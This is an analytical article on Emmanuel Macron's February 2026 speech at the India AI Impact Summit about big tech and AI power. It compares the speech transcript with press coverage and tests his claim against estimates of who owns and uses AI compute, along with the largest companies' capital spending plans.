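# Macron's warning about big tech and AI power at the India AI Impact Summit

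## The New Delhi summit and what came before it

On 19 February 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, addressed the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi. *From Modi and Macron to the US* (Davies, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI had become "a major field of strategic competition" and that "big tech got even bigger". Big tech means the largest technology companies, most of them American. Macron did not want a few of them to control AI, and he promised that Europe would keep shaping the rules with allies such as India.

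The remark drew attention partly because the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also spoke at the New Delhi summit. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Masciaga, in *Macron*, thought the French president was sketching a model of AI that could stand up to American and Chinese dominance. Macron had also hosted the previous summit, in Paris, where dozens of governments made "avoiding market concentration" one of their priorities. A year later he told many of the same governments that the largest companies had grown.

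### From safety to impact

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Representatives of 29 governments and executives from a handful of companies discussed the catastrophic harm that the most capable AI systems might do, and the meeting led to an international scientific report on those risks. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. These two meetings produced voluntary safety commitments but no binding rules. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and invited more than a thousand people, and India called its own the AI Impact Summit. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that India was the first country in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to host the series.

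The programme changed along with the names. According to PMINDIA (2026), the website of the Indian prime minister's office, seven working groups prepared the New Delhi summit, and only one of them dealt with safe and trusted AI. The rest worked on economic growth, access to AI resources, social inclusion, skills, science and resilience. More than 300 exhibitors showed their products alongside the talks. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, described a series that had grown from a modest meeting on safe use into an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair". The event was meant to display Indian technology, but one exhibitor, Galgotias University, had to give up its stall after a staff member presented a commercially available Chinese robot dog as the university's own creation.

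People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk tend to regret this drift, but it made room for Macron's subject. A meeting on the dangers of the most advanced systems mainly has to include the few governments and companies able to build them. Once the agenda turns to who gains from AI, every country has a stake, and it is hard to avoid the question of who owns the technology.

### Paris, February 2025

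Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Macron promoted France as a good place to build AI and presented an investment plan of €109 billion. On the first day he complained that Europe was too slow for investors and called on the European Union to simplify its regulation. Macron had therefore already conceded part of the argument that JD Vance, the US vice president, made against European rules on the second day.

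Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he makes four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and its growth should benefit workers. To support the second point, he criticised two European laws. These were the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and disinformation, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which he said left smaller firms to choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of massive fines. He added that some firms had blocked European users. He also said that foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and warned that America "cannot and will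 not accept that".

Vance also objected to concentration. He said AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if "massive players" came to dominate it and used it to censor people or control their thoughts. He argued that calls for strict safety rules very often came from companies that already led the market and stood to gain from rules their smaller rivals could not afford. He had a point, since a compliance department costs a firm of ten people far more, in proportion, than a firm of a hundred thousand. But this is an argument against rules that bind every firm alike, and a government can write rules that apply only to the largest. Vance's warning about American companies "with international footprints" left no room for that option, because the largest companies have the largest footprints.

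Vance left after speaking and missed Macron's closing address. Macron said that he too favoured cutting red tape but that trustworthy AI needed regulation, the German broadcaster DW reported.

The summit ended with a non-binding statement. The version published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, including France, India, China, Germany and Japan, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, widen access to AI, keep it safe and trustworthy, limit its environmental cost and strengthen international cooperation. They committed to very little on concentration, naming no company and setting no threshold for when a market is too concentrated. The closest they came to a concrete measure was a new platform to fund and support AI projects in the public interest, including their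 data and computing capacity. It may help alternatives grow, but it does nothing to restrain the leading companies.

Even so, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The American government gave no formal reasons, so observers have had to infer them from Vance's speech. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs the technology centre of the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, had expected the refusal because "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not the Trump administration's vocabulary. In Coffey's *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*, she called the two absences a "slap in the face for French diplomacy", all the more so because Macron's office had hoped an alliance of democracies would back the text, which China signed.

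The British refusal is harder to explain. Officially, the text offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had apparently declined for contrary reasons, the US because it disliked regulation and Britain because it found the statement too vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it hard to pinpoint anything in the text that the government disagreed with. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* attributed the decision to strategic alignment with the United States and to an older British preference for lighter rules than the EU's. The government did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting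 the event. Five months later, in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in almost the same words, though this consistency does not show that the stated reason was the main one.

### Who was in New Delhi

The organisers closed the summit venue to the public on 19 February for the leaders' session. Macron spoke before Modi, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also addressed the opening. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports that at least 20 heads of state and government attended, including Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind represented the companies that build the most advanced models. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, cancelled, as did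 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most of those companies depend on.

*World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India, Colombo, 2026), issued five days before the speech, lists the leaders India expected from 20 countries, 11 of them European. The leaders of the United States, China and the United Kingdom are not on the list. People who had been to earlier summits told NBC News that New Delhi was open to far more visitors but had fewer of the senior figures who make policy. Macron's natural allies were therefore well represented, but the two governments with the most power over AI, the United States and China, had sent no leader.

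Others at the summit also objected to concentrated control of AI. Indian Prime Minister Modi said in his speech that AI "must not be a monopoly, but a multiplier" and that it should be open and shared. Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". US Vice President Vance raised the same concern in his remark about massive players. These three and the French president disagree about who is concentrating power and whether regulation reduces that concentration or makes it worse.

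The speech came at the end of a three-day trip. Holzbauer (2026) called it a state visit, but the two governments' joint statement on PMINDIA (2026) described it as an official visit, Macron's fourth to India. The governments also raised their relations to a "Special Global Strategic Partnership" and called for "reformed and effective multilateralism", which means settling matters among many states through shared institutions. Both were well placed to press for this in 2026, because France held the presidency of the G7, a group of large advanced economies that includes the United States, and India chaired BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China.

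Much of the trip concerned weapons. An Indian government panel had just given preliminary approval to purchases worth $40 billion, including French Rafale fighter jets. After meeting Modi in Mumbai on 17 February, Macron said that neither country wanted to "be subjected to any form of hegemony" (Kapoor, 2026, *France's Macron in India to boost Rafale deal talks, AI ties*). The jets are a fair example of what the two leaders mean by strategic autonomy, the ability to act without another power's permission. India wants to rely less on Russia, its largest arms supplier, so it is producing more at home and buying from France. It will still depend on foreign suppliers, but on more of them, so that no single one can dictate to it. Whether the same approach can work for AI depends on how many suppliers there are.

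### What a hospital chatbot depends on

Suppose doctors at a hospital in Lyon use a chatbot to turn their notes into discharge letters. A doctor pastes in the notes and gets a draft a few seconds later. The chatbot is an application, perhaps made by a small French firm, with a login, a text box and rules about who may open which patient's file. It passes the notes to a large language model, which does most of the writing. The model is an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage, one word or piece of a word at a time.

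A model's parameters, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, store what the model has learned. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the model needs chips again every time somebody uses it. This computing capacity is called compute. Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, and they usually keep their best models' parameters private. The French firm never holds a copy. It pays to send text to the developer's model and receive text back, and the developer sets the price and terms of use and decides when to retire the version that the hospital tested.

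The model often runs in a data centre owned by a hyperscaler, one of the companies with the largest data centre operations (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Cloud software divides the centre's machines among thousands of customers. The machines contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and running a language model consists mostly of such calculations. All of this depends on a supply of electricity.

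The AI stack consists of energy, chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications. Vance used the term in Paris, where he said that the United States possessed every component, including chip design, algorithms and applications. He also promised that the most powerful AI systems would run on "American designed and manufactured chips". The manufacturing was still an aim, because the United States relies on factories in Taiwan for many of the most advanced chips.

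The hospital could instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on its own machines. The patients' notes would then never leave the building, and no company could withdraw the model once the hospital had a copy. How practical this is depends on the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, a small language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80 gigabytes, so the hospital would need 25 of them just to load the model, along with staff to look after them. The small model may well be good enough for discharge letters. Macron praised India for betting on small models of this kind and for offering start-ups 38,000 state-funded GPUs, according to IANS's *India built what no one else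 did*. The hospital's chips would still come from abroad, and the developer might decide not to publish its next model.

AI sovereignty means a country's control over the AI it relies on, and governments disagree about how much of the stack a country must own to have it. One health ministry might accept machines run by an American company if patient records stayed in France, while another might insist on a French data centre, or on a French model as well. For Modi, the requirement was ownership of the data. Under "National Sovereignty", one of the five principles he presented in New Delhi, he said that data belongs to its rightful owner. Owning the data protects the Lyon patients' privacy, but the hospital would still need a substitute to switch to if the developer, the hyperscaler or the government in Washington cut off the chatbot.

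## What Macron said about big tech and AI power

Macron spoke in English for about 17 minutes. The fullest text of the speech is a machine-made transcript of about 2,100 words, Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). The Élysée, the French presidency, does not appear to have published an official text of the New Delhi speech, although a French government website has one for a speech he gave at the Paris summit, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The machine-made transcript got several names wrong, including Mistral, a French developer of large language models, which became "MIPAL", and Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, which became "Hugging Faith". The news agencies' quotations are a useful check where exact wording matters.

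Macron began with a street vendor in Mumbai who, ten years earlier, could not open a bank account for lack of an address and papers. The vendor now accepts free, instant payments by phone. Macron credited India's public digital systems, including a digital identity for 1.4 billion people and a payment network that handles 20 billion transactions a month. He returned to the vendor in his last minute, saying that the world had told India it could not bring 1.4 billion people into the digital economy and that India had proved the world wrong. Some people now say that AI is only for the biggest players and that competing costs $400 billion. They could be wrong too, but the two cases differ in an important way. A payment network is mostly software, and adding another vendor costs almost nothing, whereas a frontier developer needs thousands of scarce chips before its model can serve anybody.

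### The argument in six steps

Between the two halves of the vendor's story, Macron made an argument about power. In the order of the speech, it runs as follows.

1. AI has become "a major field of strategic competition", and big tech has grown. As evidence of the competition he named two events, Stargate in the United States and DeepSeek in China. He gave no figure for the companies' growth and said only that many of them were "in this room".
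2. AI, GPUs and chips "are now directly translated in geopolitical and macroeconomic terms", sometimes for the best and sometimes for the worst. He asserted this without an example of either.
3. "Hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality." The last word is the French *fatalité*, something fated, so he meant that domination by any power is not inevitable. He said that France and India had demonstrated this a year earlier, and he then turned to what the two countries had built.
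4. France and India both chose independence, by different routes. India built small language models for particular tasks, and Europe invested in large ones. He supported this step with far more detail than any other.
5. "No country is bound to serve only as a market" for other countries' AI companies, which would sell it their models and take its people's data. This is a principle, and he did not explain how a country without its own AI industry could act on it.
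6. "We are determined to continue to shape the rules of the game", with allies such as India, because of shared values that include "global balance" and "efficient multilateralism". This is a statement of intent. He named no particular law, though he had just promised to use France's G7 presidency to promote the same vision.

### Stargate and DeepSeek

Stargate is a plan to build AI data centres in the United States. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released R1 the day before the Stargate announcement. R1 is an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best available model on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek said the final training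 run of the underlying model cost under $6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and the purchase of the chips, but it alarmed investors so much that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

Both events came about three weeks before Macron hosted the Paris summit. Stargate is evidence that leadership in AI belongs to whoever can spend hundreds of billions of dollars, while DeepSeek is evidence that a company with far fewer chips can get close to the leaders, at least for a while. Macron used both only as signs of rivalry. He could have returned to DeepSeek later in the speech, when he said that "the smartest AI is not the most expensive", because it was the best-known example he had.

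Macron also described the work of companies as the work of countries: "The U.S. announced Stargate. China launched DeepSeek." Private companies were to pay for Stargate, and a private company launched DeepSeek. Treating technology as a matter of state power was not unusual in early 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, had already called it "a key battleground in global geopolitics". But this treatment conflates two problems, a few companies holding too much of a market and a few countries holding too much of it. A competition authority can address the first by blocking mergers or breaking companies up. France's remedy for the second is to build its own industry or find other suppliers, and a dominant French company would then be welcome. After the sentence on big tech, nearly everything Macron said about power concerned the second problem.

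### The evidence for independence

The longest part of the speech covered models, infrastructure, talent, capital and adoption. On models, Macron said that Mistral, a little more than two years old, was worth €12 billion. He linked it to the Dutch chip-making machine manufacturer ASML, the German software company SAP and the French shipping line CMA CGM. Mistral had just announced an investment in a Swedish data centre and the purchase of Koyeb, a cloud company, and Macron saw this as the beginnings of "an actual European AI cloud". He contrasted the "granular and smart" Indian approach with the "sovereign and scaled" European one and said both were right.

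In the rest of his remarks, Macron listed the strengths of France and India. He said France had large investment pledges, nuclear electricity to run data centres, and more than 1,100 AI start-ups, and was doubling the number of AI scientists and engineers it trains. It was also backing four quantum computing companies, each with a different technology, to avoid depending on a single approach. India had 500,000 engineers and was already using AI to give 200 million farmers advice in their own dialects and 400 million pilgrims travel information.

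All this is good evidence that both countries have an AI industry, but weaker evidence that they are independent. A start-up counts towards the 1,100 whether it trains its own model or, like the firm behind the Lyon hospital's chatbot, sends every request to an American one. Knowing how much would stop working if a foreign supplier withdrew would settle the question, but Macron did not discuss this.

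He came closest when he talked about money from the United Arab Emirates, which had committed billions of euros to innovation and data centres in France. "This is not dependency," he said. "This is intelligent convergence." He described a new partnership between India and the Emirates in similar terms, with India supplying engineers and economical models and the Gulf supplying capital and infrastructure. The distinction between dependency and convergence is reasonable if either side could withdraw without much damage, but he did not say what would happen to the French data centres if the Emirati investors withdrew.

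Macron's idea of independence still allowed for American technology. In the passage where he mentioned Mistral, he also spoke of cooperation with large language models from the United States, provided that it rested on "mutual respect and independence". Independence in this sense is mostly about the terms of that cooperation. France can keep buying American models as long as it has enough of its own to bargain with.

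### Where the transcript and the press differ

In Digital Watch's transcript, the sentence about chips begins "AI, GPU, chip extensions are now directly translated", but "chip extensions" is not an established term. The Tribune's *Future of AI will be built by those who combine technology with* (2026), a dispatch from the Indian agency ANI, and The Statesman's *AI for geopolitics* (2026) both have "AI, GPU, chips". These two texts share errors, including "some time for the best" and the abbreviation "SML" for small language models, so they probably come from one source and should count as one. *Future of AI belongs to those who combine technology with humanity*, from UNI, another Indian agency, has "AI, GPUs, chips" in slightly smoother English. "Chips" is almost certainly right. Macron may have added another word that the transcription software garbled and the agencies dropped, but it would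 hardly change the claim.

A second error does change the meaning. Near the end of the transcript, Macron says "Today AI is a game only the biggest can play", which is the view he was arguing against. ANI, IANS and The Statesman all include "some say" in that sentence, and they must be right, because he went on to suggest that India, France and Europe "might have a different way". The software also turned "rather than" into "racism" three times in a row. ThePrint's *Technology with humanity* (2026), from the news agency PTI, gives the line as "bridging rather than dividing, creating rather than destroying, sharing rather than taking".

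ANI, IANS and The Statesman also cut the references to Stargate and DeepSeek and joined the sentences on either side. In their reports, Macron goes straight from saying that France and India believe in the AI revolution to saying that AI has become a field of strategic competition and that big tech has grown. Their readers could not tell what had set off the competition. PTI ended his list of shared values at "global balance", leaving out "efficient multilateralism".

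### The remarks at AIIMS

Macron had been blunter the day before. On 18 February he took questions from students at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), a public teaching hospital and medical school in New Delhi. He was there for the opening of a joint research centre, which the Indian health minister also attended, according to Sorbonne University's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Global Health* (2026).

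Business Today and Open Magazine reported his main remark differently. In Business Today's *We don't want to be dependent on US or Chinese model* (2026), he said that India, France and Europe did not want "to be dependent on a totally US or totally Chinese model" and needed "a broader one". In Open Magazine's *India, France share "same objective" on AI innovation* (2026), which drew on ANI, he said they did not want "to be totally dependent on US and Chinese models" and needed "our own balanced model". He objects only to total dependence in ANI's wording, but to a wholly American or wholly Chinese approach in Business Today's, where "model" seems to mean a way of organising AI more than a piece of software. Business Today's wording is rougher and probably closer to what he said, since an editor is more likely to tidy a speaker's English than to roughen it. Both versions fit his readiness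 the next day to work with American models.

He also admitted to the students that Europe and India were "lagging behind both the US and China", but insisted they were still in the race. He said catching up would take computing capacity, talent and capital, and the benefits would depend on how widely each sector adopted AI. He argued that France and India were right to have chosen a more frugal way of competing because the race was "already unsustainable by itself". He said the hyperscalers were buying, building or booking huge data centres worldwide. Most of them lacked energy, even in the United States, and none had clean energy, so he thought the race could not last "even on the midterm".

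The shortage of electricity was and still is a constraint on new data centres. Macron's statement about clean energy was too sweeping, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the world's largest corporate buyers of wind and solar power. It also suited France, which has nuclear electricity to spare. At the summit the next morning, he described French exports of low-carbon power as "a huge opportunity to build faster and bigger data centers". The two remarks are consistent if his objection is to building where power is scarce or dirty. In that case, he was not objecting to the size of the hyperscalers' data centres and would have been glad to host some of them.

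Reuters' *Macron talks sustainable AI and partnership with India* (2026) reports that he told the students France and India wanted AI "at the service of our humanity" and were "ready to put regulations". Also in New Delhi that Wednesday, he attacked social media companies that defend themselves by appealing to free speech. According to Washington Examiner's *Macron calls free speech ‘pure bulls***’ while blasting tech company executives*, he argued that free speech means nothing if nobody knows how an algorithm guides users from one hateful post to the next, and he called for "free algorithms, totally transparent". This was the closest he came on the trip to describing how a large technology company exercises power over people, but he was talking about social media and did not extend the point to AI models.

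### How the press presented the speech

Indian coverage mostly led with Macron's praise for India. IANS and NDTV (2026) opened with the country's digital identity and payment systems, and *From no bank account to same vendor accepting online payments* (Sonali, 2026) did not mention big tech. PTI began with inclusion, and The Tribune's staff report, *Emmanuel Macron pitches India-France partnership for responsible AI*, began with the partnership. The Statesman was the exception and opened with AI, GPUs and chips as matters of geopolitics.

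European reporters were more interested in regulation. Deccan Chronicle's *Macron Tells AI Summit He's Determined to Shape Rules With Allies* (2026), a story from the French agency AFP, led with the promise to keep shaping the rules. A longer version, B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026), mentioned Vance's speech in Paris. Kapoor's report for DW had a headline about safety. Irish Examiner's *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’*, reprinted from the Guardian, presented the speech as a reply to Washington. The previous day, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had told delegates that he would continue to "rant" against laws such as the EU's AI Act. Macron answered that "misinformed friends" were wrong to think Europe "blindly focused on regulation".

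The AI Act does not come up in the transcript, although AFP and the Guardian mentioned it as background. But a short Digital Watch news item, *Macron calls Europe safe space for AI*, reported that he had cited the Act as evidence that regulation and growth are compatible. It also fairly criticized him for giving little evidence for that view.

In the United States, the free-speech remark drew more attention. Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media’s Free Speech Arguments Are ‘Bullshit’* (2026) treated it as resistance to one of Trump's main foreign-policy goals. Its report on the summit speech, *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026), opened with the protection of children. The specialist press focused most on the argument about power. French Tech Journal's *Macron in New Delhi* described an attempt to make France and India a "third force" beyond the American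 and Chinese duopoly.

### Whether it was a warning

UNI reported that Macron had struck "a cautionary note", warning of "an alarming concentration of power". That phrase is the agency's own, and the quotation that follows it is only the familiar sentence about strategic competition and big tech. The Guardian wrote that he spoke "amid mounting concern about the concentration of AI power in a handful of companies", which was the reporter's context. GMX's *Emmanuel Macron pushes back against US criticism of Europe’s approach* placed similar background in the same sentence as his remarks. A reader could easily think that he had made the point himself.

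In the transcript, Macron says "big tech" once and never uses "concentration" or "monopoly". He names none of the large American companies and proposes no antitrust measure against them. His diagnosis, from Stargate to "sometimes for the worst", takes about 70 words, while the passage on protecting children online is more than twice as long. Towards the end, he thanks the business leaders in the room for their goodwill and commitment.

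Other speakers were more direct. The Guardian quoted Guterres as saying that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", and Modi explicitly objected to monopoly. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned in New Delhi that unchecked concentration of AI power threatened economic sovereignty and democracy, according to French Tech Journal's *SPECIAL FT WIRE EDITION*. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral competes with the leading American AI companies. Clara Chappaz, a former French minister for AI, later spoke of "a handful of states and companies that hold the keys to this technology", in Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*.

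"Warning" is therefore a strong word for what Macron said about big tech at the summit. He observed that the companies had grown, hinted that the effects were sometimes bad and moved on to what France and India could do for themselves. The word fits his remarks at AIIMS better, where he named a danger, the hyperscalers' demand for energy, and predicted that it would eventually cause them problems. It also fits what he said in Nice on 14 June 2026, when he and Modi opened Bharat Innovates, a conference for Indian start-ups and investors. Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026) quotes him describing a growing temptation "to close up the AI models and to make them a power tool". He said France and India believed in cooperation and open models.

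Macron had good reason to be polite to the tech companies in New Delhi, because he wanted their money. By July he had persuaded SoftBank, a founder of Stargate, to invest €75 billion in French data centres, according to *Macron and Modi court tech CEOs in AI infrastructure race* (Stan, 2026). Modi had secured $48 billion from Amazon. On 3 December, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that Macron was calling for faster European investment to keep up with the United States and China.

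## How concentrated AI is, and how that is measured

Macron gave no figure for the growth of big tech, and the figure needed to test his claim depends on the definition of concentration. Other speakers in New Delhi complained that too few firms sell AI, too few people make the decisions about it, or too few countries have a say. A technology can look fairly competitive by one of these standards and very concentrated by another.

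### Firms, people and countries

On the afternoon of 19 February, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told a round table of chief executives attended by Modi that "excessive market concentration" could lead to high prices and an "extractive economy". The claim about prices can at least be checked. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), he proposed open-source technology as the remedy, because anyone can modify it and run it without outside control. In his keynote that day, he said more bluntly that he did not want "three or four enormous companies" to own both the making and the deployment of AI. He argued that whoever runs an AI system must hold its "turn-on and turn-off button". European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* called the speech self-interested, since Mistral sells the alternative he recommended, but added that this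 did not make his argument wrong.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was more concerned with who makes the decisions. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he objected to letting "a handful of countries" or "a few billionaires" decide the future of AI. These are separate complaints. Ten companies could compete fiercely on price and still leave choices that affect everybody to ten unelected people. If all ten companies were American, a buyer in Nairobi would have plenty of suppliers, but the Kenyan government would have no influence over any of them. Guterres wanted every country to have a voice in a UN dialogue on AI, and he asked for a fund to give poorer countries computing power and skills.

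Modi's complaint was also partly about countries. In the official text from PMINDIA, he says some countries and companies regard AI as a "strategic asset" to be developed confidentially, whereas India believes AI benefits the world only when it is shared. His better-known line about monopoly, which did not name a monopolist, came under the heading "Accessible and Inclusive", so it was mainly about who gets to use AI.

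Among the heads of the large American AI companies at the round table, only Sam Altman of OpenAI touched on the subject. He said that no company, person or country was equipped to guide society through the change alone. Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power* reports that when the news agency PTI asked him about it, he replied that concentrating all AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even in the name of safety. Safety is a common argument for keeping the most capable models in few hands, since fewer people could then misuse them. Altman wanted instead to "democratise" AI by putting the tools in the hands of many people and countries. But OpenAI already serves around a billion users, and if everybody used its products, AI would be democratised in this way and still be highly concentrated in Mensch's sense.

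Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Brad Smith of Microsoft did not raise concentration at the round table. Pichai talked about Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. Smith acknowledged that countries need to protect their digital sovereignty and hoped they could do so while still letting technology services cross borders. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), written by an open-internet advocate, concluded that almost everyone in New Delhi opposed control by a few dominant companies but that nobody could agree what sovereignty meant. Opposing such control was easy to agree on because it did not require the dominant companies to give anything up.

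### How to count other people's chips

Market share in AI is hard to measure directly because companies bundle AI with other products and free chatbots bring in no revenue. Chips are a better starting point, because every large model needs them. No public register lists their owners, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated ownership from sales records.

Epoch AI divides the revenue that chip makers report by estimated average prices to get the number of chips of each type. It then converts the chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. A chip's value in this unit is the peak number of 8-bit operations (low-precision calculations of the kind AI models use) it can do per second, divided by the same number for Nvidia's H100. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, which Google designs for itself, count as about 2.3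 million H100-equivalents.

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Google's TPUs go to Google, Amazon's own chips to Amazon and Huawei's to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to trace because the company does not publish a customer list. It does disclose that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides. Epoch AI averaged these estimates and put Microsoft at 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue up to 2024, Meta at 11%, and Amazon and Google at 8% each. It then compared these shares with the companies' reported spending. An 11% share for Meta in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of its capital spending while it was rushing to build AI data centres. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

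They also corrected for discounts. If the largest customers buy half of Nvidia's chips and pay 5% to 10% less than everyone else, each dollar buys them 3% to 6% more chips than it would at the average price.

The results are estimates with wide margins. Epoch AI runs its model many times with different assumptions and reports the middle result. The unit does not account for memory or how fast data moves between chips, which matter a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. "Ownership" is an informal term here. A chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's, and some data centres attributed to one company partly belong to outside investors.

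### Whether big tech got bigger

By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google was the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

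Macron was comparing New Delhi with the Paris summit a year earlier. If the five companies' share of the world's AI compute rose at a steady pace, it was about 66% at the end of 2024, six weeks before Paris, and gained between four and five percentage points by the end of 2025, seven weeks before New Delhi. This is an interpolation, so the true change could be somewhat larger or smaller. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On these figures, the five companies' stock grew from about 4.4 million to about 14 million, a little more than threefold, while that of all other owners together grew about 2.6-fold. Macron was right that big tech got even bigger, though its smaller rivals also grew very quickly.

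The trend may already have been weakening when he spoke. For most of 2025, four cloud companies, not counting Meta, made up about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia put the top five, including Meta, at only slightly over half and said that its other customers had led the growth. But Google's supply of its own chips has surged since. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025, although Anthropic was planning to buy some of the new ones.

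The ownership figures are becoming outdated. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the chips sold in 2026 alone probably have more computing power than all those sold before. Ownership shares could have risen or fallen considerably as a result.

More recent figures cover spending plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) at four of the five companies, excluding Oracle.

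| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

When Macron mentioned $400 billion as the supposed price of competing, these four companies already planned to spend well over that in a single year. The October total is slightly below July's upper figure of $745 billion, mainly because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

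Not all of this spending goes to AI chips. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and data-centre buildings last much longer than the machines inside them. The companies also may not be able to keep spending at this rate, and investors may slow the build-up before any government does. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after its October results.

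### Owning compute and using it

A chatbot like the Lyon hospital's often runs on a model from one company, the frontier developer, and on machines owned by another, the hyperscaler. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used in 2025. OpenAI rented mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Google and Amazon. Counting hardware by owner therefore makes Google look dominant and OpenAI's share look tiny.

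In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models. The ranges are too wide to establish which developer used the most.

| Frontier developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
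| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

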